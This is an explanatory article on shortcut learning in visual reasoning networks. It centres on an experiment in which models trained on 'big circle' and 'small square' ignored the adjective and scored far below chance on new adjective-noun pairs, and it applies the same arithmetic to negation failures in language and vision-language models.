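# Shortcut learning in visual reasoning: how per-word defaults pass standard tests and fail on new word combinations

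## Visual reasoning tests and what a shortcut is

In machine learning, visual reasoning is the task of answering a question about an image or judging whether a statement about it is true. Shortcut learning occurs when a model reaches the right answers by a rule other than the one its designers intended, and that rule fails when the data change.

In *Is the Red Square Big?*, Pezzelle and Fernández (2019) describe a neural network that receives a picture of colored shapes and a sentence about the size of one of them, and judges whether the sentence is true. The network was usually right about whether a circle was a "big circle" and whether a square was a "small square", but usually wrong about whether a circle was a "small circle". Its training sentences had called circles only "big" (sometimes truly, sometimes falsely) and squares only "small", so the network could work out from the noun alone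 which size to check for. Given "small circle", it still checked whether the circle was big, and answered "true" if it was. In a follow-up the same year, *Big Generalizations with Small Data*, they deleted the adjective from the test sentences, and their best model scored the same as before.

### What the model takes in and puts out

The survey *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu et al., 2025) describes a visual reasoning system as a function that maps an image v and a piece of text q to an answer y.

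In sentence verification, q is a statement and y is "true" or "false". *Visual Reasoning with Natural Language* (2017) describes an early dataset for this task that uses computer-generated pictures. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) uses photographs instead. Each of its 107,292 examples pairs an English sentence with two images from the web. A typical statement is that the left image contains twice as many dogs as the right one.

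In visual question answering, q is a question and y is usually a word or a short phrase. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended version of this task, with a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. The questions can be about anything in the picture, including small details in the background.

Many networks for either format have three components. One turns the pixels into numbers, another does the same for the words, and a third combines the two and produces an answer, with no intermediate steps to inspect. During training, an algorithm compares each answer with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. In sentence verification, the label is a single bit, true or false, so it doesn't indicate which words or parts of the picture should have mattered.

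### Shortcuts, and why a random test set misses them

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts decision rules by the data they work on. A decision rule is any relationship between inputs and outputs. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new data of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut does well on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. Which rule counts as "intended" depends on what people expect of the task, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, though "small circle" leaves little room for dispute.

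Their toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. The network could therefore get the right answers by using at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels, or location. A simple network trained on these images learned to use location. It sorted new images with the same layout very well, but did no better than random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places.

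Ordinary testing can miss a shortcut because it uses images with the same layout. Researchers typically collect one body of data, divide it at random, train the model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. The second part is the standard test, also called an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed"). It is good at detecting a model that has memorized its training examples. But because the division is random, the test data has the same regularities as the training data, apart from sampling noise, so a rule that relies on those regularities still works.

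To measure how well such rules carry over to new data, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the training portion of a large question-answering dataset for crude rules of the form "if these words occur in the question and these objects occur in the image, give this answer". One rule gives "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It matched 667 training examples and was right on 98.05% of them. In the held-out validation data, it matched 291 examples and was right on 98.97%, or all but three. It fails, for example, on a question about the sports field in the background of an image, where the answer is "soccer" although the image contains a racket. A handful of such questions barely changes the average score over the whole test set.

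Finding a workable shortcut in the data doesn't prove that any model uses it. Dancette and colleagues found their rules without reference to any model, so to check models they had to gather the items on which the rules give wrong answers. Existing models were markedly less accurate on those items.

The standard test for the circles and squares contains no such items. Suppose one rule is "read the adjective, then check the size" and the other is "for circles, answer true if large; for squares, answer true if small". The two rules give the same answer on every sentence about a big circle or a small square, so no test set drawn from those sentences can distinguish them, however large it is. Distinguishing them requires a sentence such as "the red circle is a small circle".

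*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates this situation, using generated grids of colored shapes and questions such as "How many red squares are to the left of the blue circle?" In one version of the dataset, the generator places red squares only to the left of the blue circle, so a model can ignore "to the left of" and get the right number by counting all the red squares. The other version has extra red squares elsewhere, so counting them all gives too high a number. The team trained one model on each version, and each reached near-perfect accuracy on its own data. A reader could not tell from the two accuracy figures that one of the models did not need the spatial relation.

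### Familiar words in new combinations

The combination "small circle" tests compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has learned from yellow apples and green bananas and should be able to recognize a green apple. Their formal definition requires that no combination of the relevant properties can occur in both training and testing, and that the rules linking properties to images and labels stay the same.

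Both the parts and the way of combining them must be familiar. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a language-only example, in which a model has to carry out the command "jump twice and turn left". "Jump twice" and "turn left" appeared in separate training commands, and the training data also used "and" to join two actions, but it did not include the full command.

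For adjectives and nouns, the relevant combinations are word pairs. A seen pair, such as "big circle", appeared in training. An unseen pair is one that the researchers withheld from training, although each of its words appeared in other pairs. For example, "small circle" is unseen if training included "small square" and "big circle" but not "small circle" itself. The tests on seen and unseen pairs both use pictures that are new to the model, so the difference in score comes from the pairing of the words. A model that has learned a meaning for "small" that applies to any noun should score about the same on both tests.

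It is much fairer to test a network on an unseen pair of familiar words than on an unseen word, since nobody would expect it to judge sentences about a "rhombus" if the word had never come up. Camposampiero and colleagues found this contrast in more than 5,000 training runs on six image datasets. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations of properties, and none could properly handle property values that were entirely absent from training. Results on new combinations of familiar values fell in between, and models generally did worse the less a test item had in common with its nearest training example. These networks labeled images and read no sentences, so the result concerns only the visual half of the problem, but it suggests that new combinations can be hard even without language.

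Interpreting these scores requires knowing the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. For true-or-false questions with equal numbers of each answer, it is 50%. On 1,000 such questions, random guessing scores between about 47% and 53% 19 times out of 20, so a score of 20% needs an explanation as much as a score of 80% does.

Open-ended questions have no such natural zero point, so researchers compare models with crude baselines instead. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" to every question in the original VQA dataset scored 27%. A network given the questions without the images scored 48%. The best full model they tried scored 60%, only 12 percentage points more.

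### Three kinds of default

Here, a default is an answer or rule that a model uses regardless of some other part of the input. Defaults differ in which part of the input they leave out, so a check that catches one can miss another.

The simplest shortcut gives the same answer every time a given word or phrase appears and ignores the image. Goyal and colleagues measured how well this would do on the original VQA data. Always answering "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many", and "yes" for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". Because the imbalance is within each type of question, balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have removed it. Goyal and colleagues instead collected, for as many questions as they could, a second, similar image for which the same question has a different answer. Suhr and colleagues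 guarded against the same shortcut by using each of their true-or-false sentences with several image pairs, so that it is true of some and false of others.

These precautions made constant answers less successful, but they haven't stopped models from answering without using the image. *PragMatch* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which vision-language models, the large systems that process images and text together, scored above chance on questions about diagrams after the researchers removed the diagrams. The text therefore contained usable cues, though they weren't necessarily single words.

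A per-noun default is a decision rule that the noun alone determines, whatever modifier precedes it. The rule may still use the image. A network that answers "true" for large circles and "false" for small ones has to find the circle and assess its size, but it doesn't use the adjective. Pairing every sentence with both answers doesn't prevent this, because the network's answers already vary with the picture. Removing the image doesn't expose it either, because the score would collapse and an observer might conclude that the model had been reasoning about the image. Better checks are to delete the adjective or to test adjective-noun pairs that were absent from training.

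Rules that combine words with image content also seem to be more common in real data. About 90% of the roughly 1.12 million rules that Dancette and colleagues extracted involved both the question and the image, whereas earlier research on question answering had concentrated on cues in the question alone. The racket rule has the same general form as a per-noun default, but it responds to the presence of an object rather than to a noun that selects a test. Belsare and colleagues similarly separate fixed answer habits from rules that match words to visual features but ignore how the sentence relates them. They call any rule a shortcut if it predicts answers better than chance from only part of the information the task requires.

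An object default comes instead from pretraining, an initial phase of training on a huge general collection of images and text. Pretraining can leave large models with a tendency to report an object's usual properties even when an image shows something different. *Vision Language Models are Biased (2025)* tests for this with pictures of five-legged dogs and three-legged birds. Ordinary photographs can contain few of the exceptions that might correct this tendency. Goyal and colleagues asked annotators for similar images with a difference, such as a banana that was not yellow, and the annotators tended to mark requests of this sort "not possible".

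The experiment with "big" and "small" shows the per-noun default, and its design makes the other two unlikely. Each pairing of adjective and shape has as many true sentences as false ones, so always giving the same answer would score only 50% on the seen pairs, far below the better models. A plain colored circle also has no usual size that a network could have learned beforehand.

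## The experiment with "big" and "small"

"Big" and "small" are gradable adjectives, meaning that whether they apply to something depends on how it compares with a set of other things, called the reference set. Pezzelle and Fernández illustrate this with the Solar System. Mars is a small planet and Saturn a big one, while Phobos is both a big moon of Mars and a small celestial body. "Red" applies to Mars without any such comparison.

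The noun often determines the reference set, so a listener has to interpret the adjective and the noun together. Ganymede is a Galilean moon and a celestial body, so it is a Galilean celestial body. It is also a big moon, but it doesn't follow that it is a big celestial body. Barner and Snedeker (2008) considered adjectives like "big" better than adjectives like "green" for testing whether young children combine word meanings, because a child who handles the words one at a time can still get many phrases with "green" right.

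Size words are useful for testing networks because the object alone doesn't determine the answer. Earlier visual reasoning datasets mostly lacked this property. In CLEVR, a popular set of questions about computer-rendered objects, a given size always has the same label, so a network can learn "big" as a fixed visual property, much as it learns "red". Pezzelle and Fernández built MALeViC (Modeling Adjectives Leveraging Visual Contexts), a set of four datasets in which the same object can be big in one scene and small in another.

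### Where "big" begins

People have no exact rule for when a circle counts as big, but Pezzelle and Fernández needed one to label every sentence in their datasets true or false. They took it from research on the word "tall". Schmidt, Goodman and colleagues (2009), in *How Tall Is Tall?*, showed 181 adults sets of items of different heights, gave the items a made-up name such as "pimwits", and asked which were the tall pimwits. They then compared the answers with nine candidate rules.

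The worst rule was a fixed height above which everything is tall. Its predictions differed by an average of 0.28 from the share of adults who called an item tall, compared with less than 0.10 for each of the three best rules. A second experiment with 107 adults eliminated one of those three, which counted items as tall if they stood far enough above the mean. One of the remaining two used the range of heights in the set, and the other sorted the items into clusters and counted the top cluster as tall. They fit about equally well, and Schmidt and colleagues did not choose between them.

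Pezzelle and Fernández used the range rule, with area in place of height. It sets a threshold T for each reference set:

T = Max − k × (Max − Min)

Max and Min are the largest and smallest sizes in the set, and k is a number between 0 and 1. The best fit to the adults' judgments was k = 0.29, so an object is big if its size is in the top 29% of the range. (This is 29% of the distance between the smallest and largest sizes, which may contain any number of objects.)

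Suppose a scene contains circles of area 50, 70 and 100, a square of area 120 and a triangle of area 30. For a sentence about a "big circle", the reference set includes the three circles but not the square or the triangle, so T = 100 − 0.29 × 50 = 85.5. The circle of area 100 is therefore big, and the other two are small.

If the sentence called the circle a "big object", the reference set would be the whole scene, not just the circles, and T would be 120 − 0.29 × 90 = 93.9. The circle, with an area of 100, would still count as big. If its area were 90, the threshold for circles would fall to 78.4 while the threshold for the whole scene stayed at 93.9, so it would be both a big circle and a small object.

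To imitate the way speakers differ over borderline cases, the program that generated the scenes drew a new value of k for each one from a normal distribution with mean 0.29 and standard deviation 0.066, so about 95% of the values fell between 0.16 and 0.42. If the middle circle in the example had an area of 80 instead of 70, it would usually count as small, but it would count as big whenever k rose above 0.4, in about one scene in twenty. The networks have no access to k, so they shouldn't be expected to score perfectly. A rule with k fixed at 0.29 agrees with 97% of the labels on the standard tests.

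Pezzelle and Fernández assume that the threshold, which comes from judgments of "tall", also works for "big". They also count every object that isn't big as small, although people might well call a medium-sized circle neither. These simplifications don't matter much for the question about new word pairs, because the same labeling rule applies to every noun.

### Four tasks of increasing difficulty

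Each scene shows five to nine shapes on a black background. The shapes are circles, rectangles, squares and triangles in five colors. They come in ten sizes, with areas labeled from 30 to 120 in steps of ten. The sentences follow a template, such as "The white rectangle is a big rectangle", and the color and shape always identify a single object. For each true sentence, the program made a false one by replacing "big" with "small" or "small" with "big".

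In the easiest task, all the objects in a scene have the same shape, and the network has to judge whether one of them is the biggest or the smallest. The second task also has one shape per scene but uses "big" and "small" instead, so the network has to learn a size threshold as well as how to order the objects by size. In the third task, the scene contains different shapes, and the network has to judge whether something is a big or small "object" compared with everything in the scene.

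In the fourth and hardest task, the scene is mixed but the comparison covers only objects of the same shape as the one in the sentence. The network has to find the white rectangle, pick out the other rectangles, work out the threshold for that group and compare the white rectangle with it. Pezzelle and Fernández gave each reference set at least three members. They also never asked about the largest or smallest object in the whole scene, so a network couldn't answer just by noticing which object stood out.

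Each task has 20,000 items, with 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation (choosing among versions of a network) and 2,000 for testing. Every combination of shape, color, adjective and correct answer has exactly 250 items, so in the full datasets a sentence by itself gives no clue to whether it is true, and circles appear equally often with "big" and "small". The queried objects have areas from 40 to 110, because an object of 30 or 120 would have the same label in every scene.

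### How the three networks use the sentence

All three networks receive the image as a grid of numbers from ResNet-101, an image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of labeled photographs. They differ mainly in how they combine this grid with the sentence.

The simplest model, CNN+LSTM, is named after the two standard components that process the image and the words. It condenses the sentence into a list of numbers, joins that list to the image features, and passes the result to a small classifier that outputs "true" or "false". The sentence does not affect how the network processes the image before the two are joined.

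*Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced stacked attention, which uses the sentence to select parts of the image. In that paper, the network divides the image into 196 regions, compares the sentence with each one, and gives each a weight. It then adds the weighted sum of the region features to the representation of the sentence and uses the result to search the image again. When asked what is sitting in a bicycle's basket, the network might give weight to the bicycles, the basket and its contents in the first round, and mostly to the dogs in the basket in the second. Pezzelle and Fernández used two rounds.

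The third network is FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, let the sentence alter the image features themselves. The features form a stack of maps, and each map records how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place in the picture. A recurrent network reads the sentence word by word and condenses it into a single vector. From that vector, FiLM computes two numbers for every map, a scale γ and a shift β, and replaces each value F in the map as follows:

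new F = γ × F + β

A large γ makes the pattern count for more, a γ of zero removes it, and a negative γ reverses it. If one map responded to circles and another to squares, a sentence about a circle could strengthen the first and switch off the second. Real maps are rarely so clearly divided. The same γ and β apply everywhere in the picture, so the sentence determines which patterns matter but does not directly select a location. The network repeats this step in four successive blocks, each with its own γ and β values. A final stage keeps the strongest response from each map and classifies the result.

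Perez and colleagues reported that FiLM reached 97.7% accuracy on CLEVR, compared with 76.6% for stacked attention and 92.6% for people. But its design doesn't force every word to have an effect. The scales and shifts depend on a summary of the whole sentence, and training can produce nearly the same summary for "big circle" and "small circle" if distinguishing them never reduces the error.

### Results on the standard tests

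Pezzelle and Fernández tried 16 training configurations for each network on each task and ran each one three times. The figures below are the best configuration's test accuracies, averaged over its three runs. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Task | Example | CNN+LSTM | Stacked attention | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative, one shape per scene | "The yellow triangle is the biggest triangle" | 80.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
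| Threshold, one shape per scene | "The white square is a small square" | 54.6% | 93.1% | 85.5% |
| Threshold over a mixed scene | "The red circle is a big object" | 54.9% | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Threshold over one shape in a mixed scene | "The white rectangle is a big rectangle" | 55.1% | 77.5% | 87.9% |

CNN+LSTM could often find the biggest object but barely beat guessing on tasks that involved a threshold. The other two networks did well on the first three tasks. On the hardest task, CNN+LSTM scored roughly 55%, while the other two scored roughly 78% and 88%.

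FiLM had done poorly on similar tasks before. In *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) trained it on 500,000 true-or-false statements for each of several kinds of comparison. It ended near 51% on superlatives and did about as badly on most other relations between objects. Pezzelle and Fernández contrast their own result with this one, but the earlier superlatives covered position and shade as well as size, as in "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle". FiLM also did much better on Kuhnle and colleagues' relational statements, reaching about 95%, when it was first trained on simple scenes with two objects. Whether it learns to compare things seems to depend a good deal on the training data.

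FiLM's 88% accuracy on the standard test also doesn't show that it learned the threshold, because a shortcut could score just as well. Pezzelle and Fernández calculated what some simpler rules would score on the hardest task. Applying the threshold to the whole scene, without picking out the objects of the right shape, would give about 65%, so the two better networks must have been doing something else. But a network that picked out the right shapes and then treated "big" as "biggest" and "small" as "smallest" would score 92%, as high as FiLM's best single run.

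### Removing the largest and smallest objects

To separate the two, Pezzelle and Fernández made harder test sets for the third and fourth tasks without retraining the networks. They left out questions about the largest or smallest object in the scene from the third task, and questions about the largest or smallest member of the reference set from the fourth. In the example with circles of 50, 70 and 100, only the circle of 70 would qualify. A network that treats "big" as "biggest" would score 50% on either test set.

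The two better networks held up on the third task, with stacked attention scoring 86.5% and FiLM 86.9%, each down six to eight percentage points. Much of that drop occurs because objects in the middle of the range are closer to the threshold, which makes their labels less predictable. Even a rule with k fixed at 0.29 drops from 97% to about 92%. These two networks therefore seem to have learned something close to the threshold when the reference set is the whole scene.

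On the hard version of the fourth task, stacked attention's score fell from 78% to 48%, and FiLM's fell from 88% to 65%. CNN+LSTM scored 46%. Pezzelle and Fernández conclude that stacked attention had relied on shortcuts for its score on the standard version, although they couldn't fully identify them. They did find that the network tended to treat the object in question as small. It was accurate on sentences about small objects and worse than chance on sentences about big ones.

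FiLM's errors looked more reasonable, as they occurred mostly near the threshold and mostly on big objects. Big objects tend to be closer to the threshold because the rule gives them a narrower part of the size range. If the areas of a set of circles run from 50 to 100, the small ones can be anywhere from 50 to 85.5, but a big one that isn't the largest must be between 85.5 and 100. With sizes in steps of ten, its area must be 90, which is only 4.5 above the usual threshold. It would count as small whenever k fell below 0.2, in about one scene in twelve. Circles of 60 or 70 are well below the threshold, so they are clearly small.

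Pezzelle and Fernández find this pattern encouraging, because a network that had learned the threshold would make most of its mistakes on borderline objects. Judging by the average, I find it less encouraging, since 65% is far below 88% and even FiLM's best run reached only 73%.

 Its high standard score must have come partly from the largest and smallest members of each set, which are easier to judge.

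### Holding out half of the word pairs

Two details in these results suggested that the networks might be learning different rules for different shapes. Accuracy on the hard test varied somewhat between shapes, and FiLM was unstable on the second task, where each scene contains a single shape. Pezzelle and Fernández suspected that some runs had learned shape-specific strategies, and their last experiment tested this directly.

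The researchers went back to the hardest task and kept only the sentences that paired "big" with circles and rectangles, and "small" with squares and triangles. That left 10,000 items, half the dataset. They used 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for a test on seen pairs. A second test of 1,000 items used the reverse pairings: "small circle", "small rectangle", "big square" and "big triangle". They then trained each network three times, using the configuration that had worked best before.

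The reverse pairings don't require the network to recognize anything new in the pictures. The training scenes had plenty of circles that were small for their group, paired with sentences like "The red circle is a big circle", for which the correct answer was "false". Since every object is either big or small, a network that could recognize that those circles weren't big had all the visual information it needed to judge "small circle".

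None of the networks did as well on the unseen pairs as on the seen ones.

| Network | Accuracy on seen pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 0.608 | 0.404 |
| Stacked attention | 0.781 | 0.235 |
| FiLM | 0.849 | 0.153 |
| Chance level | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Networks that scored higher on familiar pairs scored lower on new ones. FiLM was the best on familiar pairs and the worst on new ones, where it gave the wrong answer about 85% of the time. Each network's two scores add up to almost exactly one, as they would if it ignored the adjective. The standard deviations across the three runs were at most two percentage points, so an unlucky starting point for training can't explain the result.

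Pezzelle and Fernández conclude that the networks learned "a default strategy per noun" instead of an abstract meaning for each adjective. In the scene with circles of 50, 70 and 100, a network that always checks whether a circle is big would accept "small circle" for the circle of 100 and reject it for the other two, getting all three wrong. They add that even four-year-olds can apply size adjectives compositionally.

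The scores on seen pairs are another, weaker hint. CNN+LSTM scored 60.8% on the reduced version of the task and 55.1% on the full version, even though the reduced version had half as much training data. The reduced version may have been easier to learn, since a network could do without the adjective.

FiLM does not fail on every new combination. Kuhnle and colleagues had withheld one color for each of six shapes, so training included no red squares or green triangles, for example. FiLM still scored 99.9% on simple statements such as "There is a red square", in a test that mixed the withheld combinations with familiar ones. But each shape appeared in several other colors during training, so the noun did not predict the color, whereas in the experiment with "big" and "small" each noun came with only one adjective.

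Pezzelle and Fernández tested only one way of assigning adjectives to shapes, and their networks were small by later standards. Apart from the ready-made image features, the networks were trained only on this task, so they had to learn the meaning of every word from 8,000 template sentences. The ready-made features probably didn't cause the failure, since a version of FiLM that learned from raw pixels did about as well on the four standard tasks, but Pezzelle and Fernández don't report that version's accuracy on unseen pairs.

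Models with much broader training still have trouble with size words. In *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP and SigLIP, two models that learned to match images with text from the web, scored 29.8% and 35.2% on prompts with "big", where guessing would give 25%. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), agreement dropped to between 48% and 54% when the question changed from "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", possibly because the vision-language models were matching keywords.

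## How ignoring a word produces scores below chance

FiLM was right only 15% of the time on sentences such as "The red circle is a small circle", where random guessing would have been right about half the time. A simple calculation gives a similarly low score for a network that ignores the adjective.

### One answer to two opposite sentences

If the circle of area 100 is red in the scene with circles of area 50, 70 and 100 and a threshold of 85.5, then "The red circle is a big circle" is true and "The red circle is a small circle" is false. A network that uses only the image and the noun has the same information for both sentences, so it gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right.

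Which one it gets right depends on how well it judges size, because by default it checks whether a circle is big.

| Network's size check | Its answer to both sentences | "big circle" (true) | "small circle" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big (correct) | "true" | right | wrong |
| Not big (mistaken) | "false" | wrong | right |

A network that ignores the adjective can therefore be right about a "small circle" only when it misjudges the circle's size. FiLM scored 15% on unseen pairs and got about 15% of seen pairs wrong. These two figures should match if the network relies on the default, so its score on unseen pairs isn't evidence of partial understanding.

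The same reasoning applies to every scene and every noun. If the network ignores the adjective, changing the adjective turns each right answer into a wrong one and each wrong answer into a right one, so:

accuracy on unseen pairs = 1 − accuracy on seen pairs

The best network on familiar pairs was the worst on new ones because the better a network judges size, the more reliably its default gives the wrong answer once the adjective changes. A default that used the usual threshold and measured every object perfectly would score about 97% on familiar pairs and 3% on new ones, rather than 100% and 0%, because the threshold varies slightly between scenes.

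The equation holds only if changing the adjective always changes whether the sentence is true. It does here, because Pezzelle and Fernández count every object that isn't big as small. If a medium-sized circle counted as neither, the sentences calling it big and small would both be false, and a network that answered "false" to both would be right both times.

The scenes in the two tests must also be equally difficult. They probably are, since they come from the same generator and the balanced design makes about half of the circles in question big in each test.

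### The published scores

The seen and unseen accuracies add up to 1.012 for CNN+LSTM, 1.016 for stacked attention and 1.002 for FiLM. Small differences from 1 are expected by luck, because a score p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 items, that is about 1.6 percentage points for a score near 50% and 1.1 points for a score near 85% or 15%. The standard error of the sum is then between 1.6 and 2.2 points for these networks, so all three sums are within one standard error of 1.

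The unseen scores are much too far below 50% to be luck. CNN+LSTM's 40.4% is six standard errors below chance, and FiLM's 15.3% is about 22 below.

These standard errors cover only the random selection of test items, not the variation between training runs. That variation was small here, but three runs are too few to measure it well.

The two tests contain different items, so the sums also can't establish Pezzelle and Fernández's claim that every instance the models got right in the seen test came out wrong in the unseen test. The two scores could add up to 1 even if FiLM's errors on seen pairs were all borderline cases and its correct answers on unseen pairs were all easy cases in which it had used the adjective properly. The direct check is to give a network the same scene with both adjectives. When Pezzelle and Fernández later did this, FiLM almost always gave the same answer for both.

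### How many answers follow the default

The two accuracies also allow a rough estimate, which Pezzelle and Fernández don't make, of how often each network followed its default. Suppose a network ignores the adjective in a share s of its answers and uses it properly in the rest, and judges size equally well in both cases. On seen pairs, the two methods give the same answers, so the accuracy a is the same whatever s is. On unseen pairs, the default is right with probability 1 − a and the proper method with probability a. The accuracy u on unseen pairs is therefore:

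u = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)a

Solving for s gives:

s = (a − u) / (2a − 1)

For FiLM, the estimate is (0.849 − 0.153) / 0.698, which rounds to 1.00. It is 0.97 for stacked attention and 0.95 for CNN+LSTM. The sampling error is about 0.02 for FiLM, 0.03 for stacked attention and 0.10 for CNN+LSTM, so all three estimates are compatible with a network that never used the adjective. The CNN+LSTM estimate is the least certain because that network scored only 61% on seen pairs, which makes the denominator small.

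The formula is unreliable when a is close to 50%. For example, a network that scores 51% on seen pairs and 48% on unseen ones would get an estimate of 1.5, but a share can't exceed 1.

The formula also assumes that the network answers in only these two ways. A network that scored 85% on seen pairs but guessed at random on unseen pairs would score 50% on the unseen ones. The formula would then give s = 0.5, which would mean that half of those answers followed the default and half used the adjective, when in fact all of them were guesses. Estimates near 1 are safer, because to score as low as 15% on unseen pairs, FiLM must have consistently given the wrong answer, which neither guessing nor correct use of the adjective would produce.

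### The same arithmetic with "not"

"Not" also reverses the truth of a sentence, so a model that ignores it should show the same pattern. *What BERT is not* (2019) provides the clearest case. It tested BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to a true and a false completion of the same sentence. BERT preferred the true completion for every affirmative sentence, such as "A robin is a ___", and for none of the negated versions, such as "A robin is not a ___". Because the scores on matching sentences were 100% and 0%, every item must have gone from right to wrong when "not" was added, which can't be inferred from the scores for "big" and "small".

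BERT didn't always ignore "not", however. In a small set of more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the larger BERT model gave the true completion the higher probability in 75% of affirmative sentences and all negated ones. *What BERT is not* attributes the difference to how often such statements occur in the training text rather than to their naturalness.

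*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 two-choice questions about images. GPT-4o negated existing questions, for example turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?", which swaps the right and wrong answers. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 92.2% on the original questions and 72.7% on the negated ones. If it had ignored every "not", it would have given the same answers to both sets and scored 7.8% on the negated one, where guessing would score 50% on average.

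The formula above suggests that this model ignored "not" in about 23% of its answers. The two versions of each question share an image and a pair of answers, so they are better matched than the two tests for "big" and "small". But some of the drop may have come from confusion rather than ignoring the word. Also, about 3% of the negated questions that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand were faulty.

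The models lost an average of 29.7 points on negated questions. In some model families, performance on these questions fell as model size increased, then rose again for the largest models. Zhang and colleagues call this only a hint of a U-shaped trend. They plausibly suggest that it occurs because ignoring "not" lowers a model's score more as the model gets better at the original questions.

By the formula, if a model ignores "not" in 90% of its answers, raising its accuracy on the original questions from 70% to 90% lowers its accuracy on the negated ones from 34% to 18%. Better vision improves accuracy on negated questions only when the model takes account of "not" in more than half of its answers. Models may be slow to reach that point because they have few examples to learn from. Only 1.1% of the conversations in the fine-tuning data of LLaVA, a typical model, contained "not".

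With more than two possible answers, ignoring a word can still push a score below chance, but the two accuracies needn't add up to 1. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports CLIP's accuracy at choosing the right caption for an image when guessing would score 25%. CLIP scored 69.1% when the right caption was affirmative and 6.8% when it only said that something was absent.

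In one example, the right caption was "A car is not included in this image", but CLIP chose "No tennis racket is present in this image". It apparently matched the words "tennis racket" to the picture and ignored the "no". On a second dataset, CLIP did better with affirmative captions (82.6%) and worse with negated ones (3.3%), much as FiLM was best on seen pairs and worst on unseen ones. This comparison is only suggestive because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

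### Chance and below chance

Random guessing on balanced true-or-false questions scores about 50%, but a score of 15% on a large test shows a consistent rule that gives the wrong answers. Reversing each of FiLM's answers on unseen pairs would raise its score from 15% to 85%, while reversing random guesses would leave the score at about 50%. Low scores can also have other causes, such as a mistake in the answer key.

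A model can follow a consistent rule and still average 50%. When Pezzelle and Fernández tested FiLM on an equal mix of seen and unseen pairs, it scored 50% overall, with 85% on one half and 15% on the other.

Stacked attention's tendency to treat objects as small was hard to see from its average score. On the hard version of the fourth task, its best run answered as if the object were small in 73% of cases. Half of the objects were small, so this tendency produced about as many right answers as wrong ones, and the run scored 49%.

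*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of word learning, contains examples of both kinds of failure. Cacioli trained small language models on sentences with made-up words, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" names a shape, "zeppo" a color and "frell" a texture. The training text describes 32 kinds of object, and objects of the same kind always share a shape but vary in color and texture. Children who learn names for such objects come to expect things with the same name to have the same shape, even when the name is new to them. Cacioli tested whether the models would learn the same expectation.

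In each test item, the model had to give a higher probability to the right shape word than to a wrong one. With nouns from the training text, it did so every time. With new nouns, models of three sizes scored between 51.0% and 51.8%, and the 95% confidence interval for each included 50%. The perfect score on training nouns showed only that the model could choose between two words. When Cacioli looked at each model's most probable word instead, it was never the right shape for models from four of the five random starting points.

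The 51% is less informative than it looks because the models had never encountered the new nouns, so nothing in their training indicated which shape each one should have. Even a learner who knew that every kind of object has its own shape would have had to guess. Cacioli also found that the models processed all the new nouns in almost the same way, because training had never adjusted their internal representations of those words. "Small circle" is different because the network has already learned a rule for "circle" and can apply it where it doesn't hold.

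A fairer test gave the models one example sentence about a new noun before asking for its shape. The right shape's average position in the models' ranking of possible words improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example had apparently made its shape word more likely in general, without linking it to the noun. This is better evidence that the models hadn't learned the regularity, though Cacioli's models were tiny and their training text was highly repetitive.

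The models scored below chance after training on a version of the text in which some kinds of object had a fixed shape and others had a fixed texture. For the fixed-texture kinds, they scored 98% to 100% when the test item included the familiar sentence pattern, but 14% to 24% when it gave the noun alone.

Cacioli offers two explanations. The models may have relied on the sentence pattern and learned nothing about which nouns go with texture, or they may have defaulted to shape words, which suited most of the training text. Only the second explains why they did worse than guessing, because models that had learned nothing about the nouns should have scored about 50%.

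### Constant answers

FiLM must have used the image, because a default that ignores it could not score 85% on the seen pairs. A constant answer for each noun would score 50% on both seen and unseen pairs. Those two scores also add up to 100%, as they must for any rule that ignores the adjective, so the sum doesn't show whether a default uses the image.

Constant answers do well when the data aren't balanced for each word. This happens in the task of deciding whether one word names a kind of another, as "cat" does for "animal". According to *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), Levy and colleagues (2015) found that classifiers trained on such pairs mostly learned which words are typical category names, rather than how the two words were related. A classifier trained on many correct pairs ending in "animal" can label any pair with that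 ending as correct, whatever the first word is.

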